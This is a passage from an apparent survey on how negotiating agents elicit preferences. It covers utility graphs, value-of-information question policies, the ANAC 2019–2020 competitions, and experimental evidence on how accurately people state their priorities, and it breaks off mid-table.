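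#### Utility graphs

Utility graphs use numbers, so they can represent trade-offs. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, study negotiations in which each issue is a yes/no choice, such as whether to include an item in a sale. The utility function is a sum of terms, one for each group of issues that interact. In the graph, each issue is a point, and a line joins two issues that affect each other's value.

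In their example, a buyer values item 1 at 7 and item 2 at 5, but the two together are worth only 7 because they overlap. Items 3 and 4 are worth nothing alone, but each adds 4 if the buyer also has item 2. Every item costs the seller 2. Items 2, 3 and 4 together are worth 13 to the buyer and cost the seller 6, so trading them yields a joint gain of 7, the largest possible. An agent that valued each item separately would trade items 1 and 2, for a joint gain of only 3.

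With n yes/no issues there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, too many to check one by one when n is large. Robu and Klein's method reduces the work by splitting the graph:

1. Combine both parties' graphs and find a few issues, called the cut set, whose removal would break the graph into separate parts.
2. Fix a yes or no for every issue in the cut set.
3. Find the best choice within each part separately.
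4. Repeat for every combination of choices in the cut set, and keep the best result.

If one issue connects two groups of ten, for example, the method checks 4,096 combinations instead of about 2.1 million.

A mediator runs the search by asking both parties how much a particular outcome is worth to them (a value query) or which of two outcomes they prefer (a comparison query). The mediator can add up the two sides' utilities from value queries and look for the highest total. With comparison queries, it looks for Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In simulations with up to 100 issues, the mediator needed roughly 4 to 5.5 times as many questions with comparison queries as with value queries.

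The number of questions also depends heavily on how the issues are connected. Robu and Klein generated graphs with 50 issues and 50 connections. The search took about 61,000 questions on average when a few issues had most of the connections, and about 807,000 when the connections were random. Both are tiny compared with the 10¹⁵ or so possible outcomes, but only software that already knows a party's preferences could answer so many questions. The method also requires the mediator to know from the start which issues interact.

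Utility graphs are therefore more useful for storing preferences than for eliciting them from a person. Even when only pairs of issues interact, four yes/no issues have six possible interactions in addition to their four weights, and twenty issues have 190. An agent that can ask only a few questions can start with the additive model and test it where an interaction seems likely. In the job negotiation, it could ask the employee to choose between bonus and vacation once at a low salary and once at a high one. It would add an interaction only if the two answers differ and still differ when it asks again.

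## What a question is worth: simulated negotiations with a cost for asking

Questions take up the user's time, and many of them cannot improve the deal. In the job negotiation, an agent working for the employee gains nothing by learning how much the employee would enjoy the top level on every issue, because no employer would agree to it. The agent also doesn't need to compare two outcomes that are both worse than one the employer has already offered. *Using utility graphs* makes a similar point about mediators, whose aim is to find a nearly efficient deal rather than to learn all of either side's preferences.

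To weigh effort against results, researchers give each question a bother cost in the same units as utility. If the bother cost is 0.01, an agent that asks five questions and reaches a deal worth 0.70 scores 0.65. Whether 0.01 is high or low depends on the stakes. The employee's best and worst deals are 99 points apart, so 0.01 is about one point, or $2,000 of salary, which is a lot to give up to avoid a question. In a trade of household electricity for the next 15 minutes, 0.01 might amount to a cent, and avoiding almost any question would be worth more than that.

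### The value of information

The value of information of a question is the utility the agent expects if it hears the answer before acting, minus the utility it expects if it acts now. Because the agent can't know the answer in advance, it averages over the possible answers:

Value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − best expected utility now

The agent should ask a question if the value of the answer is greater than the bother cost of asking. An answer has no value if it would not change what the agent does.

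*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) gives an example with two energy deals that an agent could offer to a neighbor on behalf of its user, Alice. The agent knows what deal x is worth to her. Deal y could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, with all values equally likely, so it is worth 0.75 on average. The agent has time to offer both, one after the other, and does best to start with the one it expects Alice to prefer.

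Suppose x is worth 0.70, and the neighbor has an 80 percent chance of accepting each deal. Without asking, the agent offers y first and x second. It can also ask Alice whether y is worth more than 0.75.

| | Average value of y | First offer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 0.75 | y | 0.712 |
| Alice says yes | 0.875 | y | 0.812 |
| Alice says no | 0.625 | x | 0.660 |

The two answers are equally likely, so the agent expects 0.736 if it asks. The question is therefore worth 0.736 − 0.712 = 0.024, and the agent should ask only if the bother cost is lower than that.

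Now suppose x is worth 0.60. Even if Alice says no, y is worth 0.625 on average, so the agent still offers it first. The question is therefore worth nothing, and the agent should not ask it, however small the cost of asking.

The question's value also depends on how likely the neighbor is to accept each deal. The order of the offers makes a difference only if the neighbor would accept both deals, and the probability of that is 64 percent in the first case. If the neighbor would accept each deal with a probability of only 50 percent, the probability of accepting both falls to 25 percent, and the value of the question falls from 0.024 to about 0.009. The information potential used by Magra and colleagues would be 1 in all three cases, because the question always splits the possible values of y in half.

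### Asking while bargaining

An agent can ask its questions before the talks or save some until it has seen how the counterpart responds. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) design an agent that decides in every round whether to ask the user a question, make an offer, accept one or walk away. They assume the user can give the exact utility of any outcome the agent asks about, either directly or through a series of easier questions.

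Their method comes from a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, known as Pandora's problem. A person faces several closed boxes with unknown prizes, has to pay to open each one, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman proved that the following rule gives the highest expected payoff:

1. Give each closed box an index z, the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would only just pay for itself. If x is the unknown prize and c the cost of opening the box, z is the number for which the average of max(x − z, 0) equals c.
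2. Open the box with the highest index.
3. Stop when the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the highest remaining index.

For a negotiating agent, the boxes are possible offers, and opening one means asking the user how much that offer is worth to them. The prize is the offer's utility times the probability that the counterpart accepts it, plus the utility the agent expects from further bargaining times the probability that the counterpart rejects it.

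In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software and the deadline is close. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to the user, and each question costs 0.2.

| Offer | Utility to the user | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

Offers A and B are both worth 0.5 on average, but A has the higher index because it could turn out to be excellent. The agent asks about A first. If the user values A at more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about C and then proposes it.

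This plan is optimal only if the agent may not propose or accept an outcome before asking what it is worth, a restriction that Baarslag and Gerding impose. The restriction protects the user from deals that are worse than no deal, but B and C are certain to be better than no deal. With the index rule, the agent's expected utility is about 0.35 after subtracting the cost of its questions. If it could propose C without asking, its expected utility would be 0.525, and no question would be worth its cost, because even the most valuable one, about A, would add only 0.11.

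Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten outcomes each, and varied the cost of a question from 0 to 1. They compared it with agents that asked about a random outcome each round, about every outcome, or about the outcomes with the highest expected value after costs. The index rule did significantly better than all of them at costs between 0.1 and 0.7. From about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and leave with the fallback of 0.25. The restriction also explains this result, because an agent that must ask before making an offer can't negotiate without incurring the cost of a question.

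The rule also treats outcomes as unrelated. If the employee tells the agent what one job offer is worth, the agent learns nothing about the same offer with one more level of vacation. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that when utility is additive, asking about the weights could be more effective.

### When to stop asking

Baarslag and Kaisers make the questions easier. Their agent asks only whether an outcome is worth more than some threshold, such as 0.6, and it can do so before the bargaining starts. It works as follows:

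1. Plan the best sequence of offers for the available rounds, given what the agent believes about the user and the counterpart.
2. For every possible question and answer, work out how the plan would change and how much utility the new plan would bring.
3. Ask the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and update the beliefs.
4. Repeat until no question is worth its cost, then start making offers.

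Baarslag and Kaisers prove that the agent can find the best plan by adding one offer at a time, always choosing the one that raises expected utility most, and then ordering the offers from best to worst for the user. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare every possible set of offers, of which there are about 254 million with ten rounds and 36 outcomes.

The stopping rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early, as minimax regret can. In the energy example with x worth 0.60, asking whether y is worth more than 0.75 has no value by itself. But if Alice says no, the agent could then ask whether y is worth more than 0.625, and if she says no again, it should offer x first. Together the two questions are worth 0.006. If each costs 0.003, the average cost is 0.0045, because the agent asks the second question only half the time. Asking would bring a small net gain, but under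 the rule the agent stops before the first question.

In the simulations, the agent bargained in three scenarios from a 2012 competition and could choose among 258 questions. It began with no information about the user. The counterpart made no offers. It accepted each of the agent's offers with a probability equal to its own utility for that outcome, and the agent knew these probabilities. At every question cost tested, the agent did better than agents that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to halve their uncertainty. When a question cost less than 6 percent of the maximum utility, it also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing.

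In the job negotiation, 6 percent would be worth almost $12,000 of salary. No employee would put that price on a yes/no question, so by this measure the agent could keep asking for a very long time. In practice, the user's patience is more likely to be the limit, and a small, constant cost per question doesn't capture that. Baarslag and Kaisers leave measuring realistic bother costs to future work.

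### Choosing the threshold

In 2018, Mohammad and Nakadai developed FastVOI, a faster version of this method. When an answer changes the expected utility of one outcome, FastVOI updates only the affected part of the plan. The time per question then grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes instead of the number itself, and the agent obtains the same utility.

FastVOI still needs a fixed list of questions. In *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, Mohammad and Nakadai (2019) let the agent use any threshold and show how to find the best one. They prove that a question is worth exactly nothing if neither answer would move the outcome to a different place in the planned order of offers. In the energy example, the best threshold for y turns out to be the utility of x:

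| Utility of x | Value of asking if y is above 0.75 | Best threshold | Value of asking with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.70 | 0.026 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

With the better threshold, a single question achieves slightly more than the two questions did when x was worth 0.60.

People don't think of deals as numbers between 0 and 1, so Mohammad and Nakadai turn each threshold into a gamble between the best and worst possible deals. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of gamble for single amounts. The agent built by Leahu and colleagues learns from comparisons of two outcomes, so it needs neither numbers nor gambles.

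Mohammad and Nakadai tested their method in ten competition scenarios with 11 to 1,001 outcomes, at costs from 0 to 0.1 per question. Averaged over all costs, it obtained more utility than FastVOI and than Baarslag and Gerding's index rule. One likely reason it beat the index rule is that finding an exact utility takes many questions, while a single answer can show that an outcome isn't worth offering.

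The improvement over FastVOI was small, and statistically significant only when a question cost less than 0.035. In randomly generated scenarios with ten outcomes, every method except random questioning came close to the result of an agent with full knowledge. The value-of-information methods did better than the others in larger scenarios, but needed more than a thousand times as much computing time as the index rule. An approximate version of the new method took about half as long as the exact one, with no detectable loss of utility. The open-source library NegMAS includes several of these algorithms.

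### The 2019 competition: no questions allowed

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Its main league used to give each agent its user's full utility function. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organizers changed this in 2019. They gave agents only a ranking of some of the possible outcomes, but scored them on the user's true, additive utility function. The agents could not ask for more information.

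Each of the 21 agents negotiated with every other agent five times in each scenario. AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.757, ahead of KakeSoba with 0.743 and SAGA with 0.732. The lowest score was 0.320. winkyAgent won a separate prize for fairness, measured by multiplying the two sides' utilities.

The best agents reconstructed the utility function in quite different ways. AgentGG used frequency statistics. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate utility functions and keeps those whose rankings best match the one it has. winkyAgent used gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce the error. (The linear program of Tsimpoukis and colleagues is another way to do the same job.)

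Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that a partial ranking can contain enough information to negotiate well. But no agent in the league had full information, so the scores don't show how much utility the agents lost through uncertainty. The organizers next wanted to find out how little information an agent could manage with, so in 2020 they made the rankings sparse and penalized agents for asking further questions.

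### The 2020 competition: paying for answers

Under the ANAC (2020) rules, each agent began with a ranking of outcomes that included the user's best and worst. At any time, it could submit another outcome and learn which outcomes on a list the user liked more than that one and which the user liked less. The organizers subtracted the total cost of these requests from the utility of the final deal.

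Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*, report how the tournament went. Thirteen agents competed in four domains, which had between 3 and 6 issues and between 36 and 3,072 outcomes. The initial rankings contained 10 to 75 outcomes, and negotiations lasted up to 100 rounds. A request cost 0.01 in some negotiations and 0.001 in others, far below the default of 0.1 in the published rules. These were the five finalists:

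| Agent | Average utility | Cost of requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGELParty | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

#### Asking about the counterpart's own offers

AhBuNe Agent, the winner, limits the total cost of its requests to 0.05, which allows five requests at the higher cost or fifty at the lower one. It can ask at two points. Before the talks, it asks about random outcomes if its ranking covers less than a tenth of a small domain or fewer than ten outcomes in a large one. In the last 2 percent of the negotiation, it picks out the counterpart's offers that differ most from the counterpart's opening offer, assuming these are the biggest concessions. It asks the user to rank them and proposes the best acceptable one.

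All the initial rankings in the tournament were too long for the first rule to apply. So by the published formula, the winning agent asked questions only at the very end, about the counterpart's offers. This fits the logic of the value of information, because the counterpart has already proposed these outcomes and will probably accept them, and the agent has little time left to choose.

#### Asking for the priority order

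AgentKT had the highest utility but came fourth because its requests had the highest total cost. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) explains that AgentKT makes one request for each issue and then three more, however much it already knows. For each issue, it takes the user's best outcome, changes that issue to its level in the worst outcome, and asks where the result belongs in the ranking.

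Swing weighting compares these same swings, so in the job negotiation four requests would reveal the employee's whole priority order. But AgentKT's formula would turn this order into weights of 0.375, 0.292, 0.208 and 0.125, which are much more even than the employee's true weights of 0.455, 0.273, 0.182 and 0.091. Ninagawa and colleagues later found in preliminary experiments that they could estimate utilities more accurately without fixing the weights this way.

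#### Did the questions pay off?

Two of the five finalists asked no questions, and one of them came second. Ninagawa and colleagues conclude that asking was not essential in this competition, probably because the initial rankings already contained enough information. They don't expect this to be true in general, and suggest that an agent should recognize when it knows enough.

The agents also bargained differently, so their final scores don't isolate the value of their questions. AhBuNe Agent reached a deal in only 52 percent of its negotiations, but its deals were worth 0.86 on average. Hamming Agent reached a deal in 70 percent, at an average of 0.75. In two of the four domains, the fallback was worth about 0.6, so holding out for a good deal carried little risk. Baarslag (2022) published the tournament's logs in *Results from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2020)*, but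 isolating the effect of asking would require running the same agents again with their questions switched off.

The competition also counted each request as one question, however much work it would be for a person. Placing a new outcome in a ranking of 75 can take seven comparisons, even if the agent chooses them well. AgentKT makes nine requests in the largest domain, so a real user might have to make about 60 comparisons.

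### Users who never make mistakes

In all of these simulations, the user is a program that looks up each answer in a fixed utility function, so its answers are always correct and don't change or get worse as the questions continue. The results therefore show which methods make the best use of correct answers, but not whether a person's answers would be worth the cost of asking.

Mistakes can reduce the value of a question. In the energy example with x worth 0.70, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time, the upper end of the range implied by Chen and Liu's evidence on gambles. If she says no, y is worth 0.6625 on average instead of 0.625, because she may be wrong. The agent still does better to offer x first, but the value of the question drops by half, from 0.024 to 0.012. At an error rate of 30 percent, it drops to zero.

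An agent that assumes answers are always correct would overestimate the question's value. If the question costs 0.02, the agent would ask it, expecting to gain 0.004, but would lose 0.008 on average. The agent can correct for this by including an error rate in its calculation, but it needs to know how often real people answer that kind of question incorrectly.

A simulated user with a fixed utility function also gives the same answer no matter when it is asked. Since this user responds instantly too, AhBuNe Agent can wait until the last moments to ask. A person would have to rank several unfamiliar deals just before the deadline, after seeing the other side's offers, and might rank them differently than they would have the day before.

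## How accurately people can say what matters to them

Real users, unlike simulated ones, sometimes misstate their preferences. These errors are hard to measure because nobody else knows the right answer. Researchers can instead give people someone else's priorities and check whether they express those priorities correctly.

### Turning instructions into scores

On Inspire, a web-based system for teaching and studying negotiation, students bargain on behalf of clients whose preferences the researchers invented. In one case, a singer and a record company negotiate a contract that covers the number of promotional concerts, the number of new songs, the royalty rate and the signing bonus, with 240 possible outcomes. Each student reads a description of the client's priorities, with circles or bars whose size shows how much each issue and option matters. The student then divides 100 points among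 the issues and scores the options for each, from zero for the worst to all of the issue's points for the best.

Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018), in *Wpływ błędów przetwarzania informacji w systemach wspomagania negocjacji na porozumienie końcowe*, analyzed the scores of 286 students who reached agreements in 2014, half representing the singer and half the company. Of those representing the singer, 79 percent put the issues, or the levels of at least one issue, in the wrong order, as did 82 percent of those representing the company.

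Many of these mistakes had an identifiable source. The singer cared more about the signing bonus than about royalties, but 41 percent of the singer's representatives gave royalties at least as many points as the bonus. The scoring screen listed the issues in a different order from the instructions. Half of the singer's representatives gave different weights to concerts and songs, which the singer valued equally. The company wanted 14 songs, and its instructions said that 13 were slightly worse than 15, but 60 percent of its representatives scored 13 at least as high as 15.

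In *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018) also found frequent errors in a larger sample of 706 students, who negotiated the same contract between 2015 and 2017. Only 23 percent of the singer's representatives and 31 percent of the company's had every ranking right. The differences between the students' scores and their client's, added up over the 16 levels, averaged 67 points for the singer's representatives and 73 for the company's, or 4 to 5 points per level. Students who had every ranking right were about half as far off.

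Rounding may explain some of the errors. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz, in *Representative Decision-Making and the Propensity to Use Round and Sharp Numbers*, found that people in this role use round numbers more often than precise ones. The singer's weights were 32, 32, 20 and 16, according to the researchers' measurements of the circles. Rounding them to the nearest ten gives 30, 30, 20 and 20, so the bonus and royalties end up with equal weight.

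#### Did the errors lead to worse deals?

For the 2014 students, Kersten and colleagues also counted scaling errors. A student made one by giving zero points to a level that wasn't the worst, only one point to an issue, or at least 50 points to one issue and at most 5 to another. The table shows what the deals were worth to the clients.

| Student's errors | Singer's deal | Company's deal |
|---|---|---|
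| Some ranking wrong | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Every ranking right | 81.0 | 73.7 |
| Scaling error | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| No scaling error | 80.5 | 76.7 |

Only the differences for scaling errors are statistically significant. All of the singer's representatives who made a scaling error also got a ranking wrong. Those who got a ranking wrong but made no scaling error reached deals worth 80.3 on average, almost as much as those who got every ranking right.

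Small mistakes therefore seem to have made the singer's deals only slightly worse, and large ones about 12 points worse. But Kersten and colleagues did not assign the errors at random, and a student who skims the instructions may also bargain carelessly. The company's representatives who made the ranking mistakes most common on their side even got deals worth 5 points more than those who didn't. The students also tended to overrate their deals. The singer's representatives who made scaling errors valued theirs at 77 points on average, although the singer would have valued them at 68.

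Wachowicz and Roszkowska tested the effect of scoring errors without the influence of bargaining skill. They calculated which outcome a mediator would recommend as fair, meaning the one with the highest product of the two sides' scores. They did this only for the 32 pairs, out of 353, in which both students had every ranking right. The students' scores led to the same recommendation as the clients' true scores in only 9 of the 32 pairs. The recommended deals were still almost as good, with an average product of 6,101 compared with a maximum of 6,384, which is like both sides getting 78 points instead of 80. When the rankings are right, moderate errors in the weights often change the recommended deal but make it only slightly worse for the clients.

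These students only had to read preferences in their instructions and write them down. People describing their own priorities skip the reading but have to work out what they want, and the question can influence what they decide.

### Answers that depend on the question

The elimination method assumes that each answer is a true statement about fixed weights. Psychologists and decision analysts have found several ways this assumption fails, and each affects a different step.

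#### The range of levels

An issue's weight should shrink when its levels move closer together, as with the car buyer whose five cars differ by only £200. In 1993, the decision researchers Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported that people adjust their weights too little when the range of levels changes.

This error affects the step that turns an answer into an inequality. If the salary levels in the job negotiation are only $1,000 apart, bonus outweighs salary. An employee who is thinking of salaries in general may still say that salary matters more. The agent then discards every set of weights in which bonus outweighs salary, including the true one. Asking again won't help if the employee misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

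#### Splitting an issue

People also tend to give an issue more total weight when it is split into two. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed this in experiments published in 1988. If the job negotiation split the bonus into a signing bonus and an annual bonus, the employee would probably give the two together more weight than the single bonus, even though the total money is the same.

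Here the problem arises before the first question, when the agent decides which issues to list. A uniform prior makes it worse. The prior gives bonus an average weight of one quarter when there are four issues, but a total of two fifths when bonus is split in two to make five. The agent and the employee then both overweight bonus, so the answers may not correct the prior. The agent could check by asking whether both parts of the bonus together matter more than salary, and comparing the answer with its estimated weights.

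#### Choosing and pricing

The next problem concerns combining answers to different kinds of questions. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

When offered two bets that are each worth about $3.95 on average, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. This inconsistency is known as a preference reversal. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money in the bets.

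Reversals also happen without gambles. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programs. One would cut yearly deaths from about 600 to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the first. Others saw the same programs without the first one's cost, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Nearly all named less than $55 million, which implies they would prefer the cheaper program at the original prices. People seem to give the most important issue more weight when they choose than when they name a matching amount.

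An agent that puts both kinds of answers into one version space can therefore eliminate every hypothesis even if the person has made no slip. An employee might choose one level of salary over four levels of vacation, but say three when asked how many levels of vacation would make up for one level of salary. Asking again may well produce the same two answers. The agent would do better to use one kind of question throughout, and choices between outcomes are the natural kind because it has to predict which offers the employee would choose.

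#### Preferences built while answering

Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded from such findings that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of recalling them. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak tested a similar idea with job offers in 2004. People rated features such as the commute and the vacation before and during a choice between two jobs. As they began to lean toward one job, their ratings shifted in its favor.

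If preferences form in this way, the problem is the method's basic premise that one hypothesis is true from the start and stays true. An early question about a generous vacation offer might make vacation matter more to the employee for the rest of the interview. The agent would then narrow the version space to weights that its own questions helped to create.

An agent can't assume that a negotiator's answers are accurate just because they are consistent. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the upper half named amounts 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest, depending on the product. Their answers were still consistent in that students generally agreed on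 which of two similar products was worth more. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so it is uncertain how much an arbitrary number changes what people say they would pay.

### Better procedures

Decision analysts reply that well-designed questions avoid many of these errors. The evidence is strongest for ranges. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that weights responded least to the range when people rated importance directly, more when they used swing weighting, and most when they made explicit trade-offs. A trade-off question states the amounts involved, so the person doesn't have to guess the range. However, if people answer by naming a matching amount, the most important issue may get less weight than if they had chosen between options.

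Preference reversals also become rarer when people learn that the reversals lose them money. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used people's inconsistent choices and prices to make trades in which those people lost money each time. After a few such losses, the reversals largely disappeared. An agent can instead point out to its user that two answers conflict and ask which one to keep.

Instead of giving scores, negotiators could rank complete offers, and a linear program such as UTA could work out the weights from the ranking. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018) simulated this with 13 offers. Most had the best level on every issue but one, so comparing two of them usually meant trading off only two issues. For students who had every ranking right, the resulting scores were as accurate as direct ones for the singer but less accurate for the company. However, the simulation derived the rankings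 from the students' own scores, so it tested the calculation and not whether people find ranking easier.

Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022), in *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*, found that ranking offers led to worse scores than direct rating unless the researchers supplied the offers to rank. A third version supplied the offers, included some direct rating, and let people improve the result step by step. It produced better scores, but users had mixed opinions of it. The agent therefore has to choose the offers carefully, because people who make up their own may leave out comparisons needed to calculate the scores.

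### Which questions people prefer

In *Multi-angle view on preference elicitation for negotiation support systems*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues had 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, try eight ways of expressing their preferences about holidays. The holidays varied on three issues (type, location and accommodation) with three options each, making 27 possible holidays. In one task, people ranked all 27, and the researchers used these rankings as a standard for judging the other tasks.

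In four of the tasks, people rated either single levels, such as "Alps" or "camping", or nine whole holidays. They used either a nine-point scale or an "AffectButton", a drawing of a face whose expression they changed with the mouse to show how they felt. The program then used their answers to rank the nine holidays, and people judged how well each ranking matched their preferences. They also rated effort and liking on seven-point scales.

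| What people rated | How | Effort | Liking | Judged match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Nine-point scale | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Whole holidays | Nine-point scale | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Levels | Face | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Whole holidays | Face | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Facial ratings took more effort than the scale and gave worse rankings. But adding them slightly improved a statistical prediction of people's own orderings, so they captured something the scale missed. Rating levels on the scale took the least effort of the four methods and worked about as well as rating whole holidays. Ordering the levels of each issue and then the issues themselves was almost as easy (average effort 2.0). Ordering all 27 holidays took by far the most effort, and people liked it least.

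Pommeranz and colleagues also used the answers about levels and issues to predict the order of all 27 holidays. Their rule compares two holidays on the most important issue and uses the next issue only if they tie. Ratings and orderings of levels worked about equally well, and both did better than the face. But the rule uses only the order of the answers, so a rating of 9 against 8 counts the same as 9 against 2. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an agent could gain by using the strength of people's ratings.

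In another task, people started from a random holiday and changed one issue at a time until they found their favorite, then did the same to find their least favorite. This took more effort than ordering levels and issues, and people found it less intuitive. The order of their changes did not show which issues mattered most to them, so an agent that infers priorities from how someone browses could easily be wrong.

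The task showed that people know their likes better than their dislikes. Of the 32 participants, 26 chose the same favorite in this task as when they ordered all 27 holidays, but only 14 chose the same least favorite. Swing weighting and the first questions of OQS-n start from the worst level of every issue. That level is easy to identify when everyone prefers more money to less, but with matters of taste, the agent would have to check that it has the right one.

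For 11 people (34 percent), the best and worst holidays shared at least one feature. One person most liked a relaxing holiday in an Alpine apartment and least liked a city trip with camping, also in the Alps. Pommeranz and colleagues take this as a sign that the issues interact. If utility were additive and the person cared about location, the worst holiday would be in the worst location. But someone who doesn't care about location, or is unsure which holiday is worst, could give the same answers. The share of people whose preferences interact may therefore be well below a third.

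#### Asking for trade-offs directly

Ratings of separate levels don't show what a person would give up on one issue to gain on another. Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *Acquiring user tradeoff strategies and preferences for negotiating agents*, ask about this directly, in three steps:

1. Interview the user, and suggest two issues that they could trade against each other.
2. Show a default curve of acceptable trades. Improve one issue, and ask how much worse the other could get before the user would refuse.
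3. Show default satisfaction scores for the trades on the curve, and let the user change them.

In their example, a student is renting a room. Rents range from £200 to £380 a month, and the walk to the university takes up to 30 minutes. Suppose the student would walk at most 15 minutes to bring the rent down from £380 to £350. Half the range of walking times is then worth one sixth of the range of rents, so if values rise in equal steps, rent has three times the weight of distance. The user can also make the steps unequal. For instance, the student might accept a long walk to avoid a very high rent, but not to make a moderate rent even lower.

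Luo and colleagues start from defaults to save users effort. One earlier version of their system asked about everything, which was too much work for users, and another offered only a fixed set of strategies, which was too rigid. In trials with the rental scenario, users found the new method easy to understand and efficient. But if people construct their preferences while answering, a default may influence those preferences, and a user who leaves the curve unchanged may have just accepted the suggestion. The researchers could measure this influence by showing different defaults to two similar groups of users and comparing the final curves.

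### Fatigue

Every method in this field assumes that the user keeps answering, but some people give up early, as in the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues. It is less clear whether people who continue become less accurate. In 1994, transport researchers Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that choices between travel options became more erratic as the number of questions grew. Two years later, market researchers Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme reanalyzed 21 commercial surveys in which people repeatedly chose between products. People answered faster as they went on, but their answers stayed about as reliable through at least 20 questions. Practice may offset some of the fatigue, especially when every question has the same form.

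Johnson and Orme also found that price influenced later choices more than earlier ones, while brand influenced later choices less. An agent could mistake such a shift for a change of mind. If early and late answers conflict, Mell and Gratch's rule of dropping the oldest statement keeps the late ones, which are less reliable if the person is tired. An agent can reduce this risk by asking its most important questions early and, if the interview is long, repeating one of them near the end.

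## Asking the other side: experiments in which people bargain with an agent

An agent that questions its counterpart instead of its own user has to allow for deliberately misleading answers as well as mistaken ones. Since people tend to hide their preferences from the other side, many automated negotiators ask no questions and rely on offers, which can partly make up for the missing information, according to *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*.

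An agent that bargains with a person can use both statements and offers. A false statement commits the speaker to nothing, but a misleading offer is riskier because the other side might accept it.

### Agents that guard their own preferences

An agent can get answers by sharing information only in return for them. Mell and Gratch tested this in the game that 196 people played against their four agents. Each person had ten minutes with one agent and got a ticket in a prize lottery for each point they scored.

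All four agents used the same rules for making and judging offers, including the Consistency Algorithm. Pinocchio and Grumpy answered any question about their priorities. Merlin and Rumple refused, but if the person named a favorite item, they truthfully named theirs in return. Pinocchio and Merlin were polite and looked sad when they received a poor offer. Grumpy and Rumple were curt and looked angry.

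People made more statements about their preferences to guarded agents than to open ones, by 0.43 standard deviations. Rudeness increased the number of statements made to guarded agents and reduced the number made to open ones.

The guarded agents' negotiations nevertheless produced less joint value, the sum of both sides' points (0.35 standard deviations less; F = 5.887, p = .016), and both the person and the agent scored lower. Much of the loss seems to come from negotiations that timed out, which were more common with guarded agents. Any agreement in this game has a joint value between 30 and 70 points, while a timeout is worth 8. If agreements average 60 points, ten more timeouts per hundred negotiations lower the average by about 5. Mell and Gratch don't report the value of completed deals separately, so it is unclear whether guarded agents also made worse trades.

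The agents' optimistic guess about people's priorities was already right in this game, so the extra statements could do little to make up for the lost time. The experiment therefore shows how an agent can get people to answer, but not how much the answers help the agent.

Tone also affected the results. Although the rude and polite agents followed the same rules for offers, the rude ones finished 0.42 standard deviations further ahead of their human opponents. Pinocchio, the polite and open agent, was the only one that scored less than its opponents on average.

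### Inferring priorities from offers

People who say little still make offers. Zahra Nazari and colleagues proposed a simple way to combine the two kinds of evidence, which Johnson and Gratch built into their agent. It is a frequency model, meaning that it counts how often or how strongly a person favors each issue. It works in three steps:

1. For each issue, take the running tally of positive minus negative statements.
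2. Divide the amount of the issue that the person claims in their offers by the amount they leave for the other side.
3. Average the two numbers, and rank the issues by the result.

Suppose the employee says once that salary matters more than bonus, once that bonus matters more than stock, and twice that bonus matters more than vacation. The employee also proposes level 8 on salary, 7 on bonus, 5 on stock and 3 on vacation. If the employer's share of each issue is 10 minus the level, the model gives these scores:

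| | Salary | Bonus | Stock | Vacation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
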